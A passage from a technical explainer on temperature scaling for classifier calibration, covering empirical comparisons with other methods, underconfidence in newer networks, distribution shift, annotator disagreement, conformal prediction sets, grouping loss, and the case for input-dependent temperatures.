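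The rise in ECE is also hard to interpret because ECE was already low, Maganti fitted the temperatures on only four images, and the paper reports somewhat different figures elsewhere. Training may also have contributed, because part of the loss gave vessel pixels four times the normal weight. This tends to raise their probabilities, and correcting it would take an offset like the one in Platt scaling.

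With three or more classes, even a global temperature can change the order of the inputs. Compare one input with logits 2, 0 and 0 and another with logits 2, 1 and −10:

| Logits | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | 0.787 | 0.576 |
| 2, 1, −10 | 0.731 | 0.622 |

The first input has two distant rivals to the top class, and the second has one close rival. At low temperatures, the closest rival has the most effect on confidence, so the second input has the lower confidence. As the temperature rises, distant rivals gain probability, and the number of them affects confidence more. Above about $T = 1.44$, the first input has the lower confidence.

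*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives a four-class example in which changing the temperature reorders three images by confidence. At $T = 1$ their confidences are 0.450, 0.400 and 0.380. At $T = 0.3$ the second image has the highest confidence, and at $T = 3$ it has the lowest. Early-exit networks save computation by stopping once an early layer's confidence is high enough, so reordering can change which inputs get the full computation.

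In practice, the changes in order seem to have little effect on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) studied classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is low. They compared each classifier with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy but ranks all its correct answers above all its wrong ones. For three networks trained on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling consistently lowered the ECE but left the distance from the ideal ranking almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced that distance the most. Of the earlier studies Rabanser and Papernot cite, one found that temperature scaling can improve this kind of selection, while another warned that calibration can harm it. They also cite work by Le-Coz and colleagues in which two more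 flexible methods, vector scaling and Dirichlet calibration, consistently lowered the AUROC.

A global temperature is unlikely to improve much because it uses no information beyond the logits. Two inputs with the same logits always get the same confidence, even if the classifier is far more reliable on one of them. A temperature that depends on the input can give them different confidences, and it can change how inputs are ordered by confidence even with two classes. For example, two inputs with logit gaps of 4 and 2 have confidences of 0.982 and 0.881 at $T = 1$. If the first input gets a temperature of 4 and the second keeps a temperature of 1, the first confidence falls to 0.731 and that input goes to review before the other. This is an improvement only if the first prediction really was less reliable.

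## How well a single temperature works in practice

Guo and colleagues tested temperature scaling in 2017 on 19 combinations of dataset and network. Fifteen involved images, from cropped house numbers to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and four involved text, such as sorting news articles by topic or film reviews by sentiment. Most of the image classifiers were ResNets or similar designs, which can have more than a hundred layers. The researchers measured ECE on the test set with 15 equal-width bins.

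They compared temperature scaling with five other corrections. Three were vector scaling, matrix scaling and histogram binning. The fourth, isotonic regression, maps the original probabilities to new ones with a step function that never decreases. The fifth, Bayesian binning into quantiles, averages over many ways of drawing the bins. The table gives ECE as a percentage for five of the 19 cases:

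| Dataset and network | Before | Temperature | Vector | Matrix | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 1.32 | 25.49 | 2.66 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5.48 | 1.86 | 2.23 | no convergence | 4.36 |
| Car models, ResNet-50 | 4.30 | 2.35 | 2.37 | 10.50 | 1.74 |
| 20 News (articles), small text network | 8.02 | 4.11 | 4.61 | 9.10 | 3.60 |
| Reuters (articles), small text network | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 1.58 | 1.75 |

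In Guo and colleagues' experiments, temperature scaling had the lowest ECE for 10 of the 15 image networks, although they write that it beat every other method on the image tasks. On the other five, it trailed the best method by at most 0.61 percentage points. In each of the four text cases, some other method did better, though temperature scaling still removed about half the calibration error on 20 News and more than half on the film reviews. The Reuters model was already well calibrated, and differences of a few hundredths of a percentage point on about 2,200 test documents mean little.

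### Where the overconfidence came from

In the same paper, Guo and colleagues investigated why networks had become so overconfident. On CIFAR-100, LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, had an ECE of 4.85%, while the much more accurate 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.53%. They then varied one feature of a network at a time. ECE rose when they added layers, widened layers, added batch normalisation (which rescales the signals inside a network during training) or weakened weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Stronger weight decay kept improving calibration well past the point where accuracy was best. They did not claim that any of these features causes miscalibration.

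Their proposed mechanism is the overfitting described earlier, in which the test NLL rises while the test error keeps falling. In the ResNet they tracked, this began after they cut the learning rate at epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The cut at first lowered both the test NLL and the test error.

A two-class example shows how test NLL can rise while test error falls. Early in training, a network has a logit gap of 2 on every image and classifies 71 of 100 test images correctly. Later, the gap is 4 and it classifies 73 correctly. If it classifies every training image correctly at both points, widening the gap lowers its training NLL from 0.127 to 0.018. But its test NLL rises from 0.71 to 1.10, because the wider gap barely lowers the loss on correctly classified images, while the loss on misclassified ones grows nearly in proportion to the gap.

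If training inflates all the logits by a similar factor, dividing by that factor corrects the miscalibration. Guo and colleagues found support for this when they fitted vector scaling, which allows a different multiplier for each class, and got nearly equal multipliers. They concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional".

### Is one number enough?

The failure of matrix scaling is weak evidence that there is no complicated pattern to correct. On CIFAR-100 the method had to fit 10,100 parameters to 5,000 images, so it could have failed even if such a pattern existed. Berta and colleagues examined the question in theory and with their penalised version of matrix scaling.

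Their theory starts from the two-class setting described earlier, in which the logits of each class follow a normal distribution and the exact correction is $\sigma(az^2 + bz + c)$. Write $m_0$ and $m_1$ for the mean logits of the two classes, $s_0$ and $s_1$ for their standard deviations, and $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ for the shares of examples in each class. Bayes' rule gives

$$a = \frac{1}{2s_0^2} - \frac{1}{2s_1^2}, \qquad b = \frac{m_1}{s_1^2} - \frac{m_0}{s_0^2}, \qquad c = \log\frac{\pi_1 s_0}{\pi_0 s_1} + \frac{m_0^2}{2s_0^2} - \frac{m_1^2}{2s_1^2}$$

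Temperature scaling is exact only when $a$ and $c$ are both zero and $b$ is positive. For $a$ to be zero, the classes must have equal standard deviations. If they are also equally common, $c$ is zero only when their means are mirror images, such as 2 and −2. With those means and a standard deviation of 3, $b$ is 4/9 and the ideal temperature is 2.25. If class 1 makes up 90% of the examples, $c$ becomes $\log 9$, or about 2.2. An input with a logit of 0 then has a 90% chance of belonging to class 1, but temperature scaling gives 50% whatever the temperature. Berta and colleagues see no reason why real data should meet these conditions. With more than two classes, equal spreads guarantee only that matrix scaling is enough.

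The practical test used stored predictions for 65 multi-class tabular datasets. The predictions came from seven kinds of model, only two of them neural networks, with three train-test splits for each, for a total of 1,365 experiments. The test compared methods by NLL and Brier score. No post-hoc correction can improve the refinement part of these scores, so any gain must come from better calibration.

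| Correction | Average change in NLL | Average change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.0148 | −0.0024 |
| Matrix scaling without penalties | +0.0642 | +0.0018 |
| Dirichlet calibration | −0.0089 | −0.0023 |
| Vector scaling with their penalties | −0.0174 | −0.0034 |
| Matrix scaling with their penalties | −0.0210 | −0.0046 |

In a ranking of the methods by NLL on each dataset, the penalised matrix was significantly better than every alternative. Temperature scaling had a better average NLL than no calibration, but the two were statistically indistinguishable in the ranking because ranks don't reflect the size of a gain. The comparison somewhat disadvantages Dirichlet calibration because it used the default penalty, whereas the method's inventors recommend tuning the penalty for each dataset. An early public implementation of temperature scaling made the average NLL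 worse by 0.0278 because of a faulty solver, which its developers have since repaired.

Across eight deep image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, temperature scaling alone achieved between 93% and 99% of the penalised matrix's NLL reduction. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced NLL by 0.602 and the matrix by 0.608. The matrix had a large advantage only on LeNet, a small, old network, where it reduced NLL on CIFAR-100 by 0.273, against 0.134 for temperature scaling. The claim that miscalibration is low dimensional therefore holds up well for deep image networks, the kind that prompted it, but much less well for tabular models.

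A further 2,184 experiments on two-class tabular data also supported only part of the theory. The correction with a squared term performed significantly better than the others. Berta and colleagues had expected that adding just an offset to temperature scaling would help a great deal, but it made no statistically significant difference.

Another exception comes from engineering data. In *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics*, Mohammadzadeh, Prachaseree and Lejeune (2022) trained networks on seven simulated datasets, for tasks such as predicting whether a column buckles or where a crack runs. Averaging the probabilities of ten separately trained networks consistently improved calibration, while temperature scaling helped comparatively little.

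Still, more elaborate methods have struggled to beat temperature scaling reliably. Qian, Liang and Adams (2025), in *Extending Temperature Scaling with Homogenizing Maps*, suggest that this is because temperature scaling rarely overfits. Their method extends it only slightly, replacing the straight line that maps old logits to new ones with a curve whose slope is limited so that differences between logits can only shrink. This improved calibration over temperature scaling while keeping its ability to flag images unlike any in the training data.

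### Newer classifiers and underconfidence

Ordinary training still tends to produce overconfident image networks. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), temperature scaling cut the ECE of a conventionally trained ResNet-50 from 4.16% to 1.14% on CIFAR-10. For a second ResNet-50, trained with a loss designed for good calibration, temperature scaling raised the ECE slightly, from 0.60% to 0.70%.

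Many newer image classifiers are underconfident rather than overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared older designs with three more recent ones, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, on ImageNet. The recent ones were more accurate but systematically underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced the ECEs to 1.6% and 2.1%, respectively. It barely changed the calibration of a third type of network, the Swin Transformer.

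The cause of the underconfidence is unclear. These networks differ from older ones in design, amount of pretraining data and techniques for preventing overfitting, and Hekler and colleagues did not separate the effects. A temperature below 1 corrects the underconfidence whatever its cause. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), two classifiers of brain tumours in MRI scans were mildly underconfident. Fitted temperatures averaging 0.62 reduced their ECE from about 7% to about 2%. The $T \geq 1$ safeguard would have prevented this improvement.

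More flexible corrections, including isotonic regression and a method based on smooth curves called splines, did better than temperature scaling on ImageNet. But when Hekler and colleagues adapted the networks to four medical tasks, temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable methods. On three of those tasks (breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays), however, every correction helped less than it had on ImageNet.

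In *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested two language classifiers, RoBERTa-Large and DeBERTa-v3, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Both models were severely overconfident on a set of difficult examples. Temperature scaling reduced their ECE from 27.8% to 10.6% and from 36.0% to 11.6%. Much of the remaining error came from the labels, as explained below.

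### When the data change

Fitting a temperature makes sense only if the calibration set resembles the data the classifier will be used on later, an assumption Guo and colleagues state. In practice, cameras get replaced, hospitals see new patients and weather changes. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) reports the first large comparison of how reliable measures of uncertainty are under distribution shift. According to the summary in *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), temperature scaling worked on familiar data but often failed under even moderate shift.

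Shift usually lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence. What scaling does then depends on which way it moved the confidence in the first place. The table follows two invented two-class classifiers, each with the same logit gap on every image of a given kind:

| Classifier | Images | Accuracy | Confidence before scaling | Confidence after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, $T = 1.37$ | Familiar | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
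| Overconfident, $T = 1.37$ | Shifted | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Underconfident, $T = 0.68$ | Familiar | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Underconfident, $T = 0.68$ | Shifted | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

The old temperature still helps the overconfident classifier on shifted images, but not nearly enough. It more than doubles the underconfident classifier's calibration error on those images, from 0.07 to 0.15, because its original underconfidence had partly offset the effect of the shift.

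Hekler and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. They applied 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Without correction, the older networks' ECE rose with severity, while that of the recent, underconfident networks fell. Scaling EVA with a temperature fitted on clean images therefore raised its ECE, compared with no scaling, by 1.8 percentage points at severity 4 and 3.4 points at severity 5. Natural shifts gave similar results. For ConvNeXt, scaling still improved calibration on new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, but worsened it on images chosen because an older network had misclassified them. Scaling helped the older ResNet and vision transformer somewhat on both sets.

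A single temperature can leave a large calibration error when cloud obscures satellite images. Lehmann and colleagues took 16 pretrained image networks, left their weights fixed and trained a simple classifier on top of each. On two datasets of ordinary colour images, the networks pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures had an average ECE of 2.3% in clear conditions and 44% under simulated cloud. For networks pretrained on everyday photographs, the figures were 2.4% and 25%. Temperature scaling could not correct this, because the networks were already well calibrated on clear images and a temperature fitted on those images changed their confidence very little. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet a rule for rejecting low-confidence cases rejected hardly any.

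Other methods have these problems too. Hekler and colleagues found that the advantage of the more flexible corrections shrank as the shift grew, and that temperature scaling beat them for the vision transformer at the highest severity. In the satellite study, averaging several classifiers didn't solve the problem either. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that tends to be less certain far from its training data, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) treats post-hoc calibration as a complement to such methods, and cites work in which calibrating the members of an ensemble eased the trade-off between accuracy and calibration under shift.

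The most direct remedy is to label some examples from the new conditions and fit the temperature again. The overconfident classifier in the table would need a temperature of about 6.2 on the shifted images. But refitting requires noticing the shift and obtaining labels. If familiar and shifted images arrive together, a single temperature must also compromise between 1.37 and 6.2.

### When people disagree about the label

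The definition of calibration used so far assumes that each input has one true class. But people may disagree about a blurry photograph or an ambiguous sentence, and dataset builders usually keep only the most popular answer. Suppose 70% of people call each of 100 photographs a cat and 30% call it a dog. The majority label is always "cat", so a classifier that answers "cat" is marked correct every time, and fitting the temperature pushes its confidence towards 1. If each photograph were instead labelled by one randomly chosen person, about 70 labels would be "cat" and the best confidence would be 0.7.

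Dogah (2026), in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, compared a temperature fitted to ordinary single labels with one fitted to the full spread of annotators' answers. The comparison used two datasets that record every answer. CIFAR-10H has about 51 answers for each of 10,000 small photographs, and ChaosNLI has 100 for each sentence pair. Dogah scored each temperature by the squared distance between the classifier's probabilities and the shares of people choosing each class. The temperature fitted to the full spread was higher and scored better in all nine combinations of model and data. It reduced the distance by only 0.002 to 0.003 for photographs, but by 0.045 to 0.134 for sentence pairs, where it was roughly two to three and a half times as high as the temperature fitted to single labels.

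The language figures probably overstate the effect of the labels. Dogah fitted the first temperature on a separate validation set and the second on half of ChaosNLI itself, a collection of unusually ambiguous examples. Part of the difference could therefore be ordinary distribution shift. The language models had also had only a short round of extra training, and on one part of ChaosNLI they were right just 50% to 53% of the time. (Dogah calls this near chance, although guessing among three classes would give 33%.)

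Tao and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison, fitting both temperatures on the same calibration examples. Fitting the temperature to the full spread of answers instead of majority labels improved the Brier score on ChaosNLI by 0.017 for RoBERTa and 0.020 for DeBERTa. These gains are well below Dogah's, though the models were different. ECE, measured against the answers of randomly drawn annotators, fell sharply, from 10.6% to 3.2% for RoBERTa and from 11.6% to 3.5% for DeBERTa.

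Fitting the temperature to majority labels can make calibration against individual answers worse, and the usual test against majority labels doesn't detect this. Tao and colleagues built an artificial dataset with one ambiguous group, whose answers split 70 to 30, and two clear groups. Scaling with the fitted temperature of 0.62 lowered ECE against the majority labels from 3.3% to 1.1% but raised ECE against individual answers from 6.3% to 9.6%.

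The error comes almost entirely from the labels rather than from using a single temperature. Dogah found similar gaps with isotonic regression. On CIFAR-10H, Tao and colleagues also tried Dirichlet calibration and an input-dependent temperature with majority labels, and neither did better than a global temperature. For a ResNet-50, using one randomly chosen annotator's answer per image raised the temperature from 2.03 to about 3.1 and cut the ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%, as good as using all 51 answers. Developers who still have the individual answers can do this without collecting new data.

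Majority labels are the right target when a user wants to know how often the classifier will match a panel's consensus, but estimating the chance that the next doctor would agree requires individual answers.

### Larger prediction sets

Some systems report a set of possible classes instead of a single confidence. Conformal prediction builds sets that contain the true class with a chosen probability, such as 90%, if new examples come from the same source as the labelled ones used to set its threshold. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, studied how calibrating the probabilities first affects these sets.

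They tested three ways of building a set. The simplest, LAC, includes every class whose probability is above a threshold. APS adds classes from the most likely downwards until their total probability reaches a threshold, and RAPS does the same with a penalty on long lists. The table shows the average number of classes per set, before and after temperature scaling, with a target of 90%:

| Dataset and network | Temperature | LAC | APS | RAPS |
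|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 2.71 → 4.30 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 2.88 → 4.96 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 0.98 → 1.05 |

Averages below 1 are possible because some sets are empty. The LAC sets hardly changed in size, but the APS sets grew by more than 70% on the two harder datasets. This growth came from many images, not a few extreme cases. On CIFAR-100, about a third got larger sets, about half got sets of the same size, and a small minority got smaller ones.

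A higher temperature spreads probability over more classes, so APS has to add more of them to reach a given threshold. For example, an image with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04 needs two classes to reach a threshold of 0.85. At $T = 2$ the probabilities become 0.48, 0.26, 0.14 and 0.12. The threshold also falls, because APS recomputes it from the scaled probabilities, but even at 0.80 the image now needs three classes. Dabah and Tirer prove that the threshold always falls as the temperature rises above 1. Under simplifying assumptions, they also argue that it usually falls too little to compensate, because difficult images determine the threshold, and the probabilities for those images are already spread out and change less.

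The larger sets make coverage more even across classes. Conformal prediction guarantees 90% coverage only on average, so some classes can fall well short while others exceed it. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with APS, the 5% of classes furthest from the target missed it by an average of 12.6 percentage points before scaling and 9.0 points after. Overall coverage stayed within 0.1 points of 90% throughout.

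Dabah and Tirer recommend using two temperatures. The first is fitted in the usual way and produces the confidence shown to users. The developer uses the second only to build prediction sets, and chooses it according to whether small sets or even coverage matters more. All the networks they calibrated were overconfident, with fitted temperatures above 1. When they varied the temperature from 0.3 to 2 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the APS and RAPS sets grew as it rose. Calibrating an underconfident network, which takes a temperature below 1, should therefore make its sets smaller and its coverage less even.

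## Why one temperature may not fit every input

A global temperature corrects the average level of confidence. If a classifier is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others, the best single temperature is a compromise. It can leave both groups miscalibrated even when the ECE over all inputs is zero.

A hypothetical classifier sorts texts into two classes. Half the texts are short and half are long. The logit gap between the classes is always 2, which gives a confidence of 0.88, but the classifier is right on 70% of the short texts and 95% of the long ones.

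Every text has the same gap, so the NLL is lowest when confidence equals the overall accuracy of 82.5%. That requires $2/T = \log(0.825/0.175)$, or $T = 1.29$. The same calculation within each group gives $T = 2.36$ for short texts and $T = 0.68$ for long ones.

| Temperature | Confidence, short | Confidence, long | ECE over all texts | Error within each group | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scaling) | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.056 | 18.1 and 6.9 points | 0.477 |
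| 1.29 for all | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0 | 12.5 and 12.5 points | 0.464 |
| 2.36 short, 0.68 long | 0.700 | 0.950 | 0 | 0 and 0 points | 0.405 |

The global temperature reduces calibration error on short texts but nearly doubles it on long ones. The expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show this because all the texts fall into one bin, where the errors on short and long texts cancel.

The choice of temperature changes which texts people review. With the costs used earlier (1 for a review, 10 for a missed error), they review every prediction with confidence below 0.9. At the global temperature they review all the texts, which costs 100 per 100 texts. With separate temperatures they review only the 50 short texts, which costs 50, and the 2.5 errors expected among the long texts cost another 25, for a total of 75.

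Separate temperatures also change how texts rank by confidence, which a global temperature can't do with two classes. In the example, all the texts tie under a global temperature, so the AUROC for telling right predictions from wrong ones is 0.5. Separate temperatures rank the long texts first, which raises the AUROC to 0.72. They can also reverse the order of two texts, so that a short text with a gap of 3 gets a confidence of 0.78 while a long text with a gap of 2 gets 0.95.

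### Calibration on average, within groups and for single inputs

One condition covers several strengths of calibration, as *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) points out. For the predicted class, it is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ A = a) = p$$

If $A$ carries no information, this is ordinary calibration on average. If $A$ is the group an input belongs to, such as short or long, it is group-wise calibration. If $A$ is the whole input, it is individual calibration, which requires the confidence to equal the true probability of being right on each input. Individual calibration implies group-wise calibration, which implies calibration on average. The example shows that the reverse is false.

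Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) give a medical example in *Beyond calibration*. A calibrated model assigns a cancer risk of 0.6 to a group of patients, and 60% of them have cancer. The group could still consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do.

The cost of such differences in a proper score is called the grouping loss. It comes from inputs that share the same predicted probabilities but have different true ones. If all the short texts in the example have a true probability of 0.70 and all the long ones 0.95, the original NLL splits into three parts:

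$$0.477 = \underbrace{0.013}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{0.059}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{0.405}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

The global temperature removes only the 0.013. Any other correction based only on confidence has the same limit, because it must adjust all these texts in the same way. Separate temperatures also remove the 0.059. The remaining 0.405 comes from the randomness of the outcomes, which no correction can reduce.

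### Why nobody can guarantee the right probability for a single input

If no text appears twice in the data, two different situations can produce the same results. In the first, the classifier has a 70% chance of being right on every short text because the correct label is partly random. In the second, each text has a fixed label, and the classifier is right on 70% of the texts and wrong on the rest, in no discernible pattern. The right confidence for a new text is 0.7 in the first situation and either 0 or 1 in the second.

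*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) formalizes this difficulty in a theorem about confidence intervals for the true probability. The theorem applies when the chance of seeing exactly the same input twice is zero. An interval guaranteed to contain the true probability at a given rate, whatever the distribution, must then also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least at that rate. If the true probability is 0.7 on every input, Barber's formula implies that a 90% interval must have an average length of at least 0.83, however much data is available.

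Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) proved a related result for predictions of a continuous quantity in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*. No test on a finite dataset can verify that a non-random forecaster is individually calibrated, so no training method can guarantee that it is.

To make progress, we need either a coarser question or an assumption. We can ask a coarser question by replacing each input with its group, since the same groups recur many times. According to *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021), if inputs take $M$ distinct values and there are $n$ examples, intervals can shrink towards zero only when $M$ is well below $n^2$. This is because $n$ examples form about $n^2/2$ pairs, and each pair matches with probability $1/M$ if the values are equally common. For example, 1,000 examples give plenty of matches with two length groups, but almost certainly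 none with ten billion possible texts.

A common assumption is that similar inputs have similar probabilities (smoothness). This assumption quickly becomes less useful as the number of features grows. For functions with a limited slope, Barber cites the standard rate, in which the error shrinks like $n^{-1/(2+d)}$ for $n$ examples and $d$ features. At this rate, halving the error takes about 8 times as many examples with one feature and about 4,096 times as many with ten. This favours making the temperature depend on one well-chosen property instead of the whole input.

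Temperature scaling cannot guarantee calibration, even on average, without assumptions about the data distribution. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) shows that scaling methods with a fixed formula cannot give an informative guarantee of this kind, but histogram binning can give an approximate one.

### The argument for an input-dependent temperature

The case for replacing a global temperature rests on four premises:

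1. Inputs with the same confidence differ in how miscalibrated they are.
2. A property that developers can measure on every new input predicts the difference.
3. The calibration set is large enough to estimate how the temperature should depend on that property.
4. The relation between the property and miscalibration stays the same when the classifier is in use.

If all four hold, an input-dependent temperature should give a lower NLL than a global one.

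### Does miscalibration differ at the same confidence?

*Beyond Confidence* (Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues, 2023) found that, among predictions in the same confidence range, those on atypical inputs were less accurate and more overconfident. The researchers measured an input's atypicality by how far its features, taken from the layer before the logits, lay from those of the training data. When they grouped inputs by atypicality and fitted a temperature to each group, the more atypical groups needed higher temperatures.

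Some other evidence for input-dependent temperatures is weaker than it looks. *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps* (Zhan and Shen, 2026) took CIFAR-100 images whose top logit was between 10 and 11 and split them in half by the gap between the two largest probabilities. The network was overconfident by 18.1 points on the half with smaller gaps and by 4.3 points on the other half. But images with the same top logit can have different confidences, and the half with smaller gaps tends to have lower confidences. A global temperature above 1 lowers middling confidences by more points than those near 1, so ordinary temperature scaling would remove part of the difference.

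Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, object that a global temperature above 1 lowers confidence on both right and wrong predictions. This alone doesn't show that different inputs need different temperatures. Even a calibrated classifier is wrong on 20% of the predictions it makes with 0.8 confidence, and there may be no way to tell in advance which ones.

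Perez-Lebel and colleagues provide the most serious evidence against the premise. They grouped the predictions of 15 pretrained image networks by confidence, then used a decision tree to look for regions within each group where accuracy differed. Most networks had substantial differences of this kind, called grouping loss, on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, origami and other renditions of ImageNet classes, but little or none on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Similarly, a language model that assigned topics to questions had grouping loss on five topics absent from its fine-tuning data, but there was no evidence of any on the five it had been fine-tuned on.

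This suggests that a global temperature may be adequate when the calibration set and later inputs both resemble the training data. Differences may still exist there, because the method estimates only a lower bound and works with squared errors. Two equal groups that are off by 5 points in opposite directions contribute 0.0025, compared with 0.0156 for the short and long texts. The differences are easier to find in other settings. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024), for example, reports substantial grouping loss in language models.

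### Does a measurable property predict the difference?

A property is useful for setting the temperature if it helps predict errors among inputs of equal confidence. A property can be strongly related to errors overall and still be useless for this purpose. For example, if a classifier makes more mistakes on short texts but is also suitably less confident on them, text length doesn't help set the temperature.

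*Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a plausible signal of uncertainty in image networks. Each layer in these networks combines the outputs of earlier layers, using weights that depend on the image, and evenly spread weights might indicate that the network is unsure. The researchers ran 30 tests of whether the spread was related to accuracy within narrow ranges of confidence. The smallest p-value was 0.038, but two retrained versions of the network that produced it gave 0.477 and 0.699, and chance alone would produce one or two results below 0.05 in 30 tests.

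They also trained small models to predict whether each answer was right. A model given the confidence and the spread at every layer did better than one given the confidence and spreads shuffled between images, but worse than one given the confidence alone. Comparing it only with the shuffled version would have suggested that the spread helped.

The null result doesn't rule out a small effect. When the researchers simulated labels for which using the spread could lower NLL by 0.010, the same kind of model achieved only 24% to 59% of that reduction. In the worked example, using length could lower NLL by 0.059, about six times as much. The researchers' networks had also been trained with an extra calibration loss and started out underconfident, so the null result may not carry over to ordinary training.

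### How many examples a temperature needs

The sampling error of a fitted temperature follows from the shape of the NLL curve. Let $s_i(\beta)$ be the slope that example $i$ contributes to the curve at inverse temperature $\beta$, which is the expected logit minus the logit of the true class. The fitted value $\hat\beta$ makes the average slope zero, and $\beta^*$ is the value that unlimited data would give. Let $v$ be the rate at which the average slope rises at $\beta^*$, which equals the average variance of the logit, as Mattei and Loureiro show. Then, close to $\beta^*$,

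$$\hat\beta - \beta^* \approx -\frac{1}{v}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(\beta^*)$$

If the scaled probabilities are correct, each slope averages zero over possible labels, and its variance is exactly the variance of the logit. The mean of $n$ independent slopes then has variance $v/n$. Dividing by $v^2$ and taking the square root gives the standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat\beta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n v}}$$

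For two classes with a logit gap of $g$ and a scaled confidence of $p$, the variance is $g^2 p(1-p)$, which is $4 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.84$ for the short texts.

| Group | Inverse temperature | Variance $v$ | SE, 100 examples | SE, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| Long | 1.47 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.073 |

With 100 short texts, temperatures within two standard errors of the true value range from about 1.6 to 4.9, and confidences from 0.60 to 0.78. With 1,000, the ranges narrow to 2.0 to 2.8 for temperature and 0.67 to 0.73 for confidence. Even 100 examples are usually enough to show that short texts need a higher temperature than the global one, whose inverse, 0.78, is more than three standard errors from the true inverse for short texts.

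The approximation fails for very small groups. With only 20 long texts, the classifier has a 36% chance of making no errors, in which case the fitted temperature falls to zero.

Whether separate temperatures help depends on how much the groups differ. By the same approximation, estimation error from fitting a temperature to $m$ examples raises the expected NLL on new inputs from that group by $1/(2m)$. With $n$ examples divided equally between two groups, this increase averages $1/n$ for separate temperatures and $1/(2n)$ for a global one, so the gain from splitting must exceed $1/(2n)$. The gain of 0.059 in the example exceeds this threshold with a few dozen examples. If the accuracies were 81% and 84% instead, the gain would be only about 0.0008, and splitting would need about 640 examples to break even.

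Liang and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which the improvement in NLL from using a property equals the information it adds at fixed confidence, minus the extra estimation error it causes. In their simulations where the property carried no information, an estimator that used both the property and confidence was 0.0034 to 0.0052 worse than one that used confidence alone.

Wang (2026) calculates in *The Verification Tax* that checking calibration to a given precision takes 20 times as many randomly drawn examples for a group that makes up 5% of the population as for the whole population. Developers can label fewer examples by sampling more heavily from the small group, if they can identify its members before labelling them.

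### Does the relation last?

Length may predict miscalibration only because it correlates with something else. The short texts in the calibration set might be mostly slang-filled messages, while the short texts that arrive later are mostly headlines. The classifier could then be right on 95% of these later texts, but the temperature of 2.36 would still give them a confidence of 0.70.

In the worst case, the relation reverses, with 95% accuracy on short texts and 70% on long ones. With separate temperatures, confidence is then off by 25 points on every text, and the NLL is 0.667. With the global temperature, confidence is still off by 12.5 points on each group, and the NLL is still 0.464. An input-dependent temperature can therefore be worse than a global one if the pattern it relies on no longer holds.

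Separate temperatures do better if only the mix of inputs changes. When 80% of the texts are short and accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy falls to 75%. The global temperature still gives a confidence of 0.825, which is 7.5 points too high on average, while the separate temperatures remain correct. Developers can check which situation applies by labelling a fresh sample from each group, but this takes the same data as refitting the temperatures.

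### Groups, smooth functions and learned predictors

The simplest way to make the temperature depend on the input is to divide the calibration set into groups, fit a temperature to each, and give each new input its group's temperature. *Towards Fair and Calibrated Models* (2023) does this for sensitive groups, in a method called Dual Temperature Scaling.

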